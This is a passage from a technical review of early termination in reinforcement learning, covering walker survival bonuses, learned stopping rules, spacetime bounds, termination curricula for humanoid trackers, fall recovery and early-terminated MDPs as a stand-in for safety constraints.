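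### Changing the survival bonus

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested how the design of a training environment affects learning, repeating each experiment 10 times. They changed the survival bonus on a two-legged walker, which changes the penalty for falling, but they never switched off termination at a fall.

In one experiment, walkers trained with a bonus of 1 per timestep did much better than those trained with a bonus of 0 or 5, when all were scored without the bonus. With no bonus, the walkers tended to settle on falling forward, because the reward for forward speed during the fall outweighed the reward they lost when the episode ended. With a bonus of 5, they learned to balance but never took a step.

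With a discount factor of 0.99, a per-step bonus of 1 increases the loss from a fall by as much as 99, and a bonus of 5 increases it by as much as 495. The same termination rule produced bodies that dived, walked or stood still, depending on the size of this penalty. This is hard to explain if early termination works only by removing useless data, because the rule removed everything after a fall in all three cases.

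The experiment doesn't hold the data completely fixed, however, because the data depend on what the walker does. They are mostly standing if it stands still and mostly short dives if it dives. Besides penalising falls, the bonus can discourage walking, since a walker that can already stand safely earns no more of the bonus by walking and risks losing it.

Another experiment by Reda and colleagues comes closer to isolating the penalty, although it concerns time limits. One version of the algorithm treated the end of a 1,000-step episode as a termination, and the other as a truncation. Both stopped recording at the same step and reset the body in the same way. Treating the time limit as a truncation gave significantly better results, especially for the ant and the cheetah, which reach the limit more often.

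In the cheetah task, a few wrong targets are enough to harm learning. Episodes don't end when the cheetah falls, so only one step in every thousand, the one at the time limit, gets a wrong target. In another experiment from the same paper, the cheetah earned about 2,800 per episode, or 2.8 per step, so at γ = 0.99 a state in mid-run is worth about 280. The target at the time limit is only about 3, because it leaves out all later reward even though the cheetah is still running.

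The learning target can therefore change how well a body learns to move, even when the rule for collecting data stays the same. The penalty in this experiment does harm because the agent can't avoid a time limit. An agent can avoid falling by changing its behaviour, but this experiment doesn't show how much a penalty for falling helps.

### Stopping episodes that haven't failed

The opposite test would remove unproductive data without adding a penalty. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) comes close with a method called LEAST, short for "learn to stop". It ends an episode when the agent seems to be repeating a poor attempt and has little left to learn from it, even if the agent hasn't fallen or broken a limit.

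LEAST keeps a record of recent episodes. At step $i$ of a new episode, it compares the estimated value of the agent's current action, $\hat{Q}_i$, with the median estimate at the same step in the record, $\epsilon_i$. It also checks how surprising the situation is. If $G_i$ is the current size of the learning signal, which is large when the value estimate is wrong, the method calculates

$$\omega_i = \frac{\text{median of recent } G \text{ at step } i}{G_i}$$

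For a positive median, it stops the episode if

$$\hat{Q}_i < \omega_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Suppose the median value at step 100 is 200 and the current estimate is 150. If the learning signal is its usual size, ω is 1 and the threshold is 200, so the episode stops. If the signal is twice that size, ω is 0.5 and the threshold drops to 100. The episode then continues because the agent, though doing badly, can still learn from it.

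The published pseudocode does not record stops in the stored data, and its learning target always includes the value of the next state. A stop is therefore a truncation, and the agent loses no future reward from it. If the code that Liu and colleagues ran works the same way, any improvement must come from the data and the extra resets, or from other changes they made at the same time.

In a set of mazes with long dead ends, an ordinary agent's score stuck at about 60 out of 100 as the mazes grew longer, while the score with LEAST hardly dropped. With LEAST, the agent's stored data also held a smaller share of steps that had low value and offered little to learn from. On four simulated bodies, LEAST improved the final results of three common learning algorithms, averaged over five runs each. On the cheetah, one algorithm learned more slowly at first with LEAST, then overtook the version without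 it. The results also varied more between runs.

The main complication is that LEAST does more than stop episodes. Liu and colleagues found that on some tasks, such as the ant, an agent could return to the same poor behaviour after a reset because its policy hadn't changed, so they made its actions more random whenever early stops became frequent. Extra randomness can help an agent escape a local optimum without any change to when episodes end. When they tested the parts of the method separately in the maze, the check on the learning signal improved on a threshold based on value alone. This suggests that the choice of when to stop matters, at least in that task.

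Liu and colleagues also recommend switching LEAST on only after 10 to 20 per cent of training for the simulated bodies, because the early value estimates are unreliable. On the ant, starting it after 750,000 steps gave a score of about 6,800, compared with 5,500 when it started after 250,000. *DeepMimic*, however, makes its argument about the beginning of training, when a character falls almost every time. The LEAST results support the general claim that unproductive data slow learning, but they don't show how much data collected after a fall matter at that early stage.

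Stopping episodes based on too little data can also hurt learning. When LEAST based its threshold on an initial record of 50 episodes, the ant scored about 4,700, with large differences between runs. With 250 episodes, it scored about 6,800. Early termination at a fall avoids this problem because the designer decides in advance which data to leave out, though that judgment may be wrong.

### Gaps in the data

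*Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* (2021) ends an episode and subtracts a penalty when a two-legged robot falls. According to the paper, this keeps the robot from wasting training on states from which it can't recover, but the robot also explores fewer states overall.

Reda and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by varying the starting pose of a two-legged walker. The walker normally starts with its joints close to a standard pose, and one trained this way scored about 2,460. It scored only about 200 when its starting angles were drawn from half of each joint's range, while a walker trained with those varied starts scored about 1,790 on the same test. Narrow starts made learning faster and gave a higher score under familiar conditions, but the resulting walker could not cope with unfamiliar poses.

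Early termination also limits the data from the end of an episode. If training stops whenever the character falls, it gets no practice at getting up. This is a problem for a robot that will eventually fall in a real building, but not for an animated backflip, because the animator can discard a failed attempt.

### Keeping the data cut and setting the penalty by hand

These experiments support both explanations. The penalty can remove traps, and its size affects whether a walker dives, walks or stands still. Removing unproductive data also appears to help, even without a penalty. But none of the experiments tried all four arrangements on the same body, so we don't know how much each effect contributes to the gain on the backflip. The effects may also depend on each other, because a penalty for falling is of little use with only seven attempts per update, and raising that number to 273 is of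 little use if falling isn't penalized.

A more recent method provides most of what a direct test would need. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, present a set of tools for training humanoid robots. When a robot falls, their method ends the episode but adds the lost future value back to the final reward, and then subtracts a fixed amount σ:

$$y = r + \gamma V(s') - \sigma$$

With σ = 0, the episode is truncated at the fall, so data collection stops there without a penalty. Raising σ adds a penalty without changing the rule for collecting data. A designer could compare the two settings on a backflip to see what the penalty contributes. Zhao and colleagues use σ = 5 for all their tasks and scale the rewards automatically so that this value suits each one.

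The penalty is larger than it looks. Because the episode always ends at the fall, the algorithm never collects data from the fallen state $s'$ and has to guess its value from similar states just before a fall. But the penalty has already lowered the value of those states. If the network gives the states before and after the fall the same value $V$, then

$$V = r + \gamma V - \sigma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{r-\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

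At γ = 0.99, subtracting 5 at each fall lowers this value by 500, the figure Zhao and colleagues give. In practice, the shift depends on how well the network distinguishes a falling robot from a fallen one. The future value is added back to make the ending neutral before σ is applied, but it is a guess about states the robot never experiences. The same difficulty would affect any test that treats a fall as a truncation.

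Most designers don't run such tests, and some now use early termination for much more than falls. Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026), in *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, teach a simulated humanoid to push itself along on a skateboard without recorded motion to copy. Besides a time limit and a check for simulation faults, nine rules end the episode, each blocking a way to collect reward without skating properly. They cover cases such as standing with both feet on the board, crouching too low, twisting away from the board and tipping it over.

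The termination rules take effect at different stages of training. At first, most episodes end because the foot on the board slips more than 5 centimetres from where it started, so the robot must learn to keep that foot still before it can earn much reward by moving. Later, more episodes end because the board has travelled too far. Soenessardien and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, since the robot works on one problem after another without any change to the environment. In three training runs, the robot learned to move the board at an average of 0.27 metres per second, and its episodes lasted about half of the 20-second limit.

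They suspect that the rules against slipping and twisting were especially important, but they didn't test this by removing the rules one at a time. They also started from a policy that could already walk, without testing whether the robot needed it. The result shows that a robot can learn to skate under these rules, but not which rules it needs or whether a 6-centimetre foot slip should end an episode.

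## How strict should the failure condition be?

The skateboarding robot's limit of 5 centimetres on foot slip is a strict failure condition, while DeepMimic's rule is looser and ends an episode early only at a fall. A designer who has a recorded motion to copy can be much stricter and end the episode as soon as the body strays a set distance from the recording. Such a rule gives the agent so much information about the task that it can sometimes replace the reward for imitation. It also cuts off more of the agent's experience, which can make a difficult motion impossible to learn.

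### Limits in place of an imitation reward

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, trained animated characters without an imitation reward. A spacetime bound limits where the body may be at a given moment. In their basic set of bounds, the centre of mass must stay within 0.2 metres of the recorded motion in each direction, the joints and the root of the skeleton within 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees), and the hands and feet within 0.5 metres. The character receives a reward of 1 for each step inside all the bounds. If it breaks any of them, it receives 0 and the episode ends.

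If the character stays inside the bounds for $T$ steps, its return is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the return can't exceed 20. Every step inside the bounds earns the same reward, so the agent can only increase the return by staying inside longer.

Ending the episode when the character leaves these bounds teaches a motion because the bounds move with the recording. If the recorded walker moves at 1 metre per second, a character that stops breaks the 0.2-metre bound after 0.2 seconds, which is six steps at 30 decisions a second, and its return is about 5.3. If only a fall ended the episode, the same character could stand still and get the full return of 20.

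An imitation reward lets a character accept a few low-scoring steps in a difficult passage if that helps it stay upright and earn more reward later. Spacetime bounds prevent this by ending the episode if the character skips the passage. Ma and colleagues tested this on a break dance with two full turns in the air. Characters trained with bounds performed the turns, whether or not they also received an imitation reward. A character trained in the same framework with only the imitation reward left out the difficult parts, and one trained with DeepMimic failed completely. The results were similar for two jogging motions that an animator had sketched from a few poses, but there the bounds helped because they left the character free to depart from a physically implausible sketched motion. In both cases, the evidence is a visual comparison of animations, without a score.

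They did count how much training each system needed before a character could perform a skill for 20 seconds without falling:

| Skill | Spacetime bounds (million steps) | DeepMimic (million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 4.1 | 23.8 |
| Run | 4.1 | 19.3 |
| Dance | 10.0 | 24.6 |
| Run and jump | 11.0 | 24.1 |
| Roll | 12.3 | 23.0 |
| Cartwheel | 17.4 | 30.5 |
| Backflip | 41.2 | 31.2 |
| Jump | 41.6 | 25.7 |

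The bounds don't fully explain the faster results. Ma and colleagues also gave their character the recorded joint angles as a default, so the network only had to learn corrections, and they started more episodes at the difficult moments. They report that both changes help. Even so, the jump and the backflip took longer to learn than with DeepMimic. They don't explain why, though both motions include a take-off where a small error ends the episode soon afterwards.

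Since the bounds keep the character close to the recording, the designer can use the reward to shape style. Ma and colleagues rewarded characters for moving with more or less energy, or for taking up less space, and obtained new styles of cartwheel and dance. When they replaced the bounds with an imitation reward and averaged it with the style reward, most attempts went wrong. With equal weights the style didn't appear, and with 80 per cent of the weight on style every attempt failed. Restoring the bounds while keeping the mixed reward prevented failure at every weight they tried.

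The exact size of the bounds matters more for some motions than for others. Looser bounds produced a visibly more relaxed walk, because there are many ways to walk. Physics allows few ways to do a cartwheel, so loose bounds gave much the same cartwheel as moderate ones, while bounds that were too tight made training fail. For a motion like the cartwheel, loose bounds are the safer choice when a designer is unsure.

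### Tightening or loosening during training

A designer can also change the limits as training goes on, which researchers call a termination curriculum. They disagree about the direction.

In *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019) start with a strict failure condition and loosen it during training. Their characters earn a reward between 0 and 1 at each step for imitating a walk and keeping to a target speed. An episode ends if the reward for any step drops below a threshold, which falls steadily from 0.75 to 0.5. Early in training, a character that makes a mistake goes straight back to a pose from the reference walk, so it practises almost entirely near the motion it should learn. The lower threshold later lets it practise correcting larger errors.

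Babadi and colleagues compared this curriculum with no threshold and with fixed thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on three characters with five runs each. For the two-legged characters, the curriculum gave the highest average reward, and the fixed threshold of 0.75 was unstable. For a four-legged wolf, the curriculum and the fixed threshold of 0.75 did about equally well, which they attributed to the wolf being hard to knock over under any policy.

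If the averages are per step and come from training episodes, a strict threshold raises them automatically by keeping low-reward steps out of the data. This could inflate the curriculum's advantage over no threshold, but it can't explain the advantage over a fixed threshold of 0.75, whose average would be raised even more by the same effect.

Work on humanoid robots has mostly started with a loose failure condition and tightened it during training. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) train a robot to copy athletic movements from video. At first they end an episode only when the robot is 1.5 metres away from the reference motion, then they gradually tighten the limit to 0.3 metres. They report that if the limit is strict from the start, a robot learning to jump fails so often that it learns to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties for landing badly.

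*ASAP* gives termination a reward weight of −200, while the weights on all its tracking rewards add up to 7.45. If each tracking reward is at most 1 per step, one termination cancels the reward from about 27 steps of perfect tracking, on top of the lost future reward. With a limit of 1.5 metres, a clumsy jump is less likely to trigger this penalty, so the robot can learn to balance first. The later limit of 0.3 metres also makes staying on the ground a failure, at least when the reference body rises by more than that.

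In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a schedule of this kind with strict limits from the start. They trained a humanoid on videos of martial artists in three stages. The first stage allowed an error of 0.5 metres in torso height and 90 degrees in any joint, and the second allowed 0.3 metres and 22.5 degrees. The third loosened the limits to 0.5 metres and 30 degrees because it added stronger pushes and random changes to gravity and the robot's mass. On a sideways flip with a full turn, training under the second-stage limits throughout stalled at a reward of 7.8, while staged training reached 54.6.

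That is a large gap, but it comes from one motion, and the stages differ in more than their limits. The second stage adds rewards for balance and motor power, and the third changes the physics. The result shows that strict limits can leave a robot stuck at the start of training, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from relaxing them.

The two directions may suit different kinds of reference. Babadi and colleagues generated their reference walks by searching in a physics simulation with the same characters, so a policy that followed them closely was possible from the beginning. A video of a human backflip contains no information about forces, and a robot may be unable to follow the same path with its own motors. If the limits are tight, every episode ends before the robot can find its own way to do the flip. Ma and colleagues similarly advise tightening fixed bounds when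 the recording is good and loosening them when it is poor. This explanation is untested, because Babadi and colleagues didn't try tightening the limits during training and Lei and colleagues didn't try loosening them.

### Limits in current humanoid trackers

A motion tracker is a policy that makes a robot follow a reference motion, and one tracker can often follow any of thousands. Recent trackers are typically trained with episodes that end when the robot strays too far from the reference. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which several later systems build on or use as a baseline, ends an episode if the height or tilt of the torso, or the height of a hand or foot, differs too much from the reference. Horizontal drift doesn't count, so a push that moves the robot half a metre sideways need not end the episode.

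Trackers published in 2026 use similar limits. *X-WBC* (2026), which trains one policy for several robots, allows errors of 0.25 metres in the height of the root, hands and feet, and 0.8 radians (46 degrees) in the root's orientation. The *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) allows the same 0.25 metres of height error at the pelvis, ankles and wrists, and limits tilt to about 47 degrees. It also ends the episode if the pelvis drifts 0.25 metres in any direction, which is a much stricter limit when the robot is pushed. Tasks with objects have used looser limits. In *HDMI* (2025), where a robot learns to open doors and carry boxes, the limits are 0.5 metres and 1.2 radians (69 degrees), with a minimum of 25 steps. The same limits apply to the object, and losing contact with it can also end the episode.

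The agreement on a quarter of a metre looks more like convention than the result of testing. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) set out to measure the effects of design choices that other researchers copy from system to system. They varied six, including how much of its recent history the policy receives and how stiff the motors are. They did not vary the termination limit, although their episodes also end when the robot strays too far. Each training run took about 25 hours, so testing another choice would have added a lot of training time.

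In many of these systems, the limits also affect where new episodes begin, because designers use the record of failures to choose starting points. Liao and colleagues divide a long motion into one-second sections and start more episodes in the sections that lead to failures. This gives the robot more practice at the difficult parts, which helps if it can learn them. Lei and colleagues object that a jump reconstructed from video may be physically impossible at its highest point. The robot would then fail there every time, and the sampling method would keep starting episodes there. They prefer to start episodes at slow-moving moments in the reference, before or after the jump. On a backflip, this led to longer episodes earlier in training.

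The choice of limit can also distort test results. If a test stops when the robot strays past the limit, a policy that fails early is scored almost entirely on the easy opening of each motion. *HIGenNTO* (2026) avoids this by recording the failure and letting every attempt run to the end. *Athena-WBC* (2026) measures the success rate at many limits and finds that the ranking of policies changes with the limit. A success rate at a single limit may therefore favour whichever policy suits that limit.

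### What the robot never practises

If episodes end when the robot falls, it can't practise getting up, but it can still practise handling stumbles. A tight tracking limit may end the episode before the robot has even begun to stumble. In *Stubborn*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that ending every episode at a large tracking error prevents a policy from learning to recover.

Recovery can be trained separately. HumanUP and HoST, both from 2025, are policies for standing up from various fallen positions. In tests by Lei and colleagues, successful attempts took an average of 6.7 seconds with HumanUP and 2.1 seconds with HoST. Neither policy can follow a reference motion, so the robot needs a second policy for its ordinary work and a way to switch between them. Other researchers work on the fall itself. According to Lei and colleagues, SafeFall (2025) switches to a protective policy,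 and FIRM (2025) uses a few demonstrations to train one policy to prevent falls, soften them and get up afterwards.

An attempt can also end before the damage is done. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues train a second policy to return the robot to its starting state, and abort an attempt when that policy's estimated value suggests that it may soon be unable to bring the robot back.

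Another approach keeps a single policy and relaxes the failure condition while the robot recovers. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) sets aside some of its simulated environments for recovery and suspends the usual termination rules there for 3 seconds. A robot that is still down after that is reset. Early in training, an upward force of random size helps the robot stand, so it more often reaches states worth learning from.

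Lei and colleagues allow the same 3 seconds, or 150 steps, for a policy that also tracks motions. The extra time applies only when the robot's shoulder height is far from the reference. Otherwise, a tracking error ends the episode immediately. To produce realistic falls, they switch off the simulated motors, let the robot collapse under gravity, and start some episodes from the resulting pose.

Their experiments on a five-minute Tai Chi routine separate the effect of this allowance from the rest of the method. When the robot started on the floor with no allowance, every episode ended after one step because a fallen robot is already outside the limits. With the allowance but no ordinary tracking episodes mixed in, episodes settled at about 150 of a possible 500 steps because the robot used up its 3 seconds without standing. Only the full method, which mixes fallen and ordinary starts and adds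 rewards for recovery, reached 500 steps. Without the reward for regaining height, the robot tracked part of the motion but didn't recover from falls.

So the relaxed rule is necessary here, but it only provides time. Something else has to make standing up worthwhile, and learning to stand up is slow. Training took about 16,000 rounds, compared with 2,500 for a policy that only tracked the motion. When the finished policy succeeded, it stood up in 0.7 seconds on average, and it also worked on a physical robot. Lei and colleagues add that such speed isn't always desirable, because a violent recovery wears out the motors and can endanger people nearby.

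Allowing time for recovery can also bring back behaviour that strict limits had ruled out. Yang and colleagues compared a fixed allowance of 200 steps (4 seconds) with their preferred method, in which each step outside the limits has a small probability of ending the episode. They pushed a dancing robot at 5 metres per second, 40 times for each method, and counted a recovery if it returned to within 0.15 metres of the reference. The robot recovered in 97.5 per cent of trials with the fixed allowance, 90 per cent with the random ending, and 55 per cent with neither.

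The fixed allowance has the best score, but the robot sometimes used it to skip difficult passages, standing still while the reference moved on and rejoining the dance at an easier point before its 4 seconds ran out. Yang and colleagues caution that a high recovery rate doesn't show that the robot performed the steps in between.

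## Can early termination replace an explicit safety constraint?

A simulated dancer that strays a quarter of a metre from its reference does no harm, and the designer sets that limit only to help it learn. Other limits matter in themselves, such as a car's distance from a pedestrian or the pressure in a chemical plant. For these, researchers usually set up a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and solve it with an algorithm designed for constraints. Sun and colleagues instead propose ending the episode when the agent exceeds its cost budget and training it with an ordinary learning algorithm.

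### Turning a budget into an ending

Suppose the walker incurs a cost of 1 each time a knee touches the ground, and its budget $C$ is 2 per episode. To build what Sun and colleagues call an early-terminated MDP (ET-MDP), the designer adds the running cost to the state:

$$b_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} c_\tau$$

Two walkers may be in the same pose when one has made no touches and the other has used up its budget of two. The next touch ends the episode only for the second walker. Without $b_t$, the state wouldn't contain enough information to predict what happens next, so the problem would no longer be a Markov decision process.

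The designer also adds an absorbing state, $s_e$. While $b_t \le C$, the walker moves and earns rewards as before. When a third touch takes $b_t$ above $C$, the walker goes to $s_e$, receives the termination reward $r_e$ and earns nothing more. (Read literally, the published reward formula gives the walker $r_e$ on every later step, but the proof and the pseudocode add it once.)

Sun and colleagues prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in the ET-MDP is also the best policy in the original problem. A policy that stays within the budget produces exactly the same episode in both problems, so its return doesn't change. A policy that exceeds the budget at step $h$ collects its rewards up to that step and then $r_e$. The best return in the ET-MDP is therefore the larger of these two:

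$$\max_{\pi\ \text{within budget}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t \qquad\qquad \max_{\pi\ \text{over budget}}\ \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t + r_e\Big)$$

Lowering $r_e$ reduces only the expression on the right, so if some policy stays within the budget, a low enough $r_e$ makes the best such policy optimal.

The proof doesn't specify how low $r_e$ must be, but a simple bound follows from it. If every reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, a policy within the budget earns at least 0, and one that exceeds it earns at most $H r_{\max} + r_e$. Any $r_e$ below $-H r_{\max}$ is therefore low enough. For an episode of 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is −1,000. Many problems need only a much smaller penalty. Sun and colleagues used −10 for mazes and −1 in their other experiments.

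The proof also uses undiscounted rewards, while the learning algorithm in the experiments discounts them. With discounting, the required penalty also depends on how early a violation becomes unavoidable, as in the threshold that Thomas and colleagues derived.

### A limit on every run or on the average

The proof assumes that nothing in the environment is random, so a policy always incurs the same cost from a given starting state. A standard CMDP allows randomness and limits only the average cost. This difference can change which policy is best.

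Suppose the budget is 1, and a policy has a cost of either 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its average cost is 1, so the CMDP allows it, but the ET-MDP ends the half of its episodes that cost 2. We can compare this policy with a careful one that always costs 1 and a reckless one that costs 0 or 4. For simplicity, assume all of the cost falls on the last step, so that termination takes away no other reward.

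| Policy | Cost of an episode | Average cost | Reward | Value in the ET-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Gambling | 0 or 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 + r_e/2 |
| Reckless | 0 or 4 | 2 | 11 | 11 + r_e/2 |

The CMDP rules out the reckless policy and selects the gambling one. In the ET-MDP, the reckless policy always beats the gambling one, because an episode ends in the same way whether it exceeds the budget by 1 or by 3. No value of $r_e$ therefore makes the agent choose the gambling policy. It chooses the reckless policy if $r_e$ is above −10 and the careful one if $r_e$ is below −10.

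With a low $r_e$, early termination solves a stricter problem, in which every run has to stay within the budget. Designers often want this, since driving well in one episode doesn't make a car safe if it hits a pedestrian in another. But some budgets only make sense as averages. In PointGather, a standard test in which a simple robot collects apples and avoids bombs, the budget is an average of 0.1 bombs per game, or one every ten games. A limit of 0.1 on each game would allow no bombs.

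Early termination cannot replace a safety constraint that must hold during training, because the agent learns where the limit is by crossing it. Ending the episode only prevents further violations in that episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) requires the agent to stay above a safety threshold at every step, including during training. Its example is a Mars rover, which cannot start again after rolling into a crater. The rover has to begin in places already known to be safe and assume that nearby places are about equally safe, so that it can explore outwards a little at a time.

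### Does early termination need less training?

Sun and colleagues also argue that solving the ET-MDP takes less experience than solving the CMDP. They analyse a case in which the agent incurs a cost when it enters an invalid state and can never return to a valid one. Let $|\mathcal S|$ be the number of states and $|\mathcal S_c|$ the number of invalid ones. Early termination replaces all the invalid states with the single state $s_e$, so the agent has only $|\mathcal S| - |\mathcal S_c| + 1$ states to learn about.

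They measure progress by regret, the total reward that an agent loses during training compared with the best policy. According to their result, the worst-case regret of any algorithm on the CMDP exceeds that of a good algorithm on the ET-MDP by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|}{|\mathcal S| - |\mathcal S_c| + 1}$$

With 1,000 states, of which 900 are invalid, the factor is 1,000/101, or about 9.9.

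Sun and colleagues calculate the ratio from two known regret bounds, the lower bound for the CMDP and the upper bound for the smaller ET-MDP. Both bounds have the form $2H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ and apply to deterministic problems with $|\mathcal S|$ states, $|\mathcal A|$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Every algorithm's regret reaches this amount on at least one such problem, and some algorithm never exceeds it on any of them.

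However, the two bounds concern different tasks. To apply the lower bound to CMDPs, Sun and colleagues choose a problem with a constraint so loose that every policy satisfies it. Early termination would have no invalid states to remove, so $|\mathcal S_c| = 0$ and the ratio is slightly less than 1. The upper bound is much smaller only for tasks with many invalid states, and Sun and colleagues don't prove the lower bound for those tasks. If the hard problem used only the valid states, the ratio would again be just under 1. The formula therefore doesn't establish a gain on any particular task.

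It is still reasonable to expect early termination to save training. An agent that carries on after a violation may spend much of its training on states it should never visit again, and episodes that end early take fewer steps. But a constrained algorithm could save the same effort by not training on states beyond the limit. Experiments are needed to show whether early termination saves training in practice.

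### Crossing a maze without touching lava

In the first experiments by Sun and colleagues, an agent starts at the centre of a square maze 16 units wide and has 32 steps to reach a target on the right-hand edge without touching lava. It receives 30 for each step at the target and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. Touching lava ends the episode with an $r_e$ of −10.

The termination reward $r_e$ is needed here because the ordinary rewards are negative until the agent finds the target. An agent that wandered for the whole episode would lose 3.2, so without $r_e$ it would score higher by walking into the lava immediately. Setting $r_e$ to −10 makes entering the lava worse than wandering for the whole episode.

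Sun and colleagues compared their method with two algorithms for constrained problems. PPO-Lagrangian penalizes costs with an adjustable weight. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) makes small changes to the policy, chosen to keep the predicted cost within the limit. They also tested TD3, the ordinary learning algorithm their method builds on.

| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
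|---|---|---|
| Early termination with a context model | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |

The method in the top row includes a context model because early termination alone caused a problem that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. An untrained agent moves at random, so in an open space it eventually visits almost everywhere. But when lava surrounds the start and every contact ends the episode, nearly all its experience comes from near the starting point, and the neural networks have to extrapolate to the rest of the maze.

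A context model is a small recurrent network that processes the agent's last few states, actions and rewards one step at a time and condenses them into a short list of numbers. The policy and the value network each take such a list as an extra input. Sun and colleagues borrowed the idea from research on agents that have to adapt quickly to new tasks. They treat each starting state as a separate task, hoping that what the agent learns near the centre will carry over to places it hasn't reached.

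To test this, they compared TD3 with and without the context model in two versions of the maze, one where the agent could start anywhere and one where it always started at the centre. TD3 did much better with the context model when the agent started at the centre. They argue that the context model must be helping the agent generalise, not remember the past, because the agent's current position is all the information it needs in a maze.

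That may be right, but it makes the table harder to interpret. If plain TD3 also trained with early termination, as the discussion of limited state visitation implies, then an ordinary algorithm with early termination solved each maze only twice in ten attempts, no better than the constrained algorithms did on the easy maze. Most of the success in the top row would then come from the context model. That model also outperformed TD3 in 13 of 16 standard control tasks that Sun and colleagues ran without constraints, so it may simply be a better learner.

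The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian has another weakness. TD3 is off-policy, so it stores old experience and reuses it many times, whereas CPO and PPO are on-policy and discard each batch of experience from the current policy after using it. The maze experiments lasted 100,000 steps, which gives the on-policy algorithms only about 100 batches if each batch is 1,000 steps. In the pseudocode for the context model, the networks are updated after every step. On-policy algorithms often do badly with so little experience, however they handle constraints.

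A fairer test would train TD3 with the context model in two ways, once with a Lagrangian penalty and episodes that continue after a violation, and once with early termination. Sun and colleagues didn't include the Lagrangian version, so the maze results show that their complete method works but not that ending episodes handles a constraint better than a Lagrangian penalty does.

### Budgets of 25, 50 and a tenth of a bomb

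Three further tasks, PointGather, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, allow the agent some cost. PointGather's limit is 0.1 bombs per game. The other two come from Safety Gym, a set of test environments that OpenAI released in 2019. In them, a simple robot or a car moves around a flat area to reach goals, and contact with a dangerous region incurs a cost of 1. The budget per episode is 25 for the robot and 50 for the car.

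Sun and colleagues set the budget to zero in all three and ended each episode at the first cost, which they call a tightened approximation. With the context model, this method reached a higher final reward than the constrained algorithms while keeping costs low.

Another version of the car experiment used the actual budget of 50 and gave the agent its remaining budget and time as extra inputs. The agent with a budget of zero incurred lower costs and also earned more reward. The higher reward seems odd, because any policy that never incurs a cost also satisfies a budget of 50, so the best policy under the larger budget must be at least as good. The agent with the larger budget probably earned less because it also had to learn when a cost is worth incurring, which makes the problem harder.

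The approximation fails if the task can't be completed without a violation. In Sun and colleagues' counterexample, the agent starts inside a closed ring of costly ground and is allowed to cross it once. With the budget set to zero, every crossing ends the episode, so the agent never learns what to do on the other side. The full ET-MDP avoids this problem because it tracks the running cost and ends the episode only at a second crossing.

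Sun and colleagues also varied $r_e$ in these three tasks. Lower values made the agents more cautious, with slightly lower rewards and lower costs. If their proof applied here, lowering $r_e$ beyond the threshold would not change the best policy. But they describe the Safety Gym tasks as random, and in a random environment an agent can keep giving up reward to reduce the chance of a violation. Incomplete learning could also make the agents more cautious as $r_e$ falls.

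Because $r_e$ is only −1, much of the penalty in these tasks has to come from lost future reward. The printed pseudocode leaves out the step that sets future value to zero after a violation, so as written it would treat the ending as a truncation with a small penalty. The step is probably missing only from the pseudocode, because Sun and colleagues adapted the standard TD3 code, which includes it.

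### Bodies that must not fall

Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best policy would obey it anyway, and tight if it changes which policy is best. A rule against entering lava is tight when the lava lies between the agent and its target. A rule against falling is usually loose for an agent that has to run, since falling slows it down.

They tested loose constraints on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. They removed the survival bonus during training, because a body whose episodes never end early collects the whole bonus whatever it does. With early termination, TD3 learned to move all three bodies, with or without the context model. Without early termination, neither version learned to move any of them. (Reda and colleagues found that walkers without a survival bonus tended to dive forwards. The −1 for a fall may have helped to prevent that here.)

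This comparison is cleaner than the maze comparison because the learning algorithm stays the same while the termination rule changes. It confirms that early termination can determine whether an agent learns to walk. But it provides little evidence about safety constraints, because a designer with a good enough learning algorithm doesn't need a loose constraint to get the right policy.

### How often does the agent still fail?

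An older method combines early termination with an explicit safety constraint. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki define error states, which end the episode, and define risk as the probability of reaching one. The agent must maximize reward while keeping the risk below a threshold ω.

They object to using a large negative reward for failure as the alternative because the designer wouldn't know how much risk remains. In their example, a chemical plant may explode, and the reward measures the plant's output. They consider it inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from the output when people's lives are at stake.

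Their algorithm learns the value $V$ and the risk ρ (rho) separately and maximises a combination of the two:

$$\xi V - \rho$$

The algorithm starts with ξ (xi), the weight on reward, at zero, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can. It then raises ξ step by step until the risk in some state exceeds ω. If the same discount factor applies to reward and risk, maximising their weighted combination is equivalent to adding a termination reward of $-1/\xi$. The agent still learns from a penalty for failure, but the algorithm chooses the size of that penalty by checking the risk.

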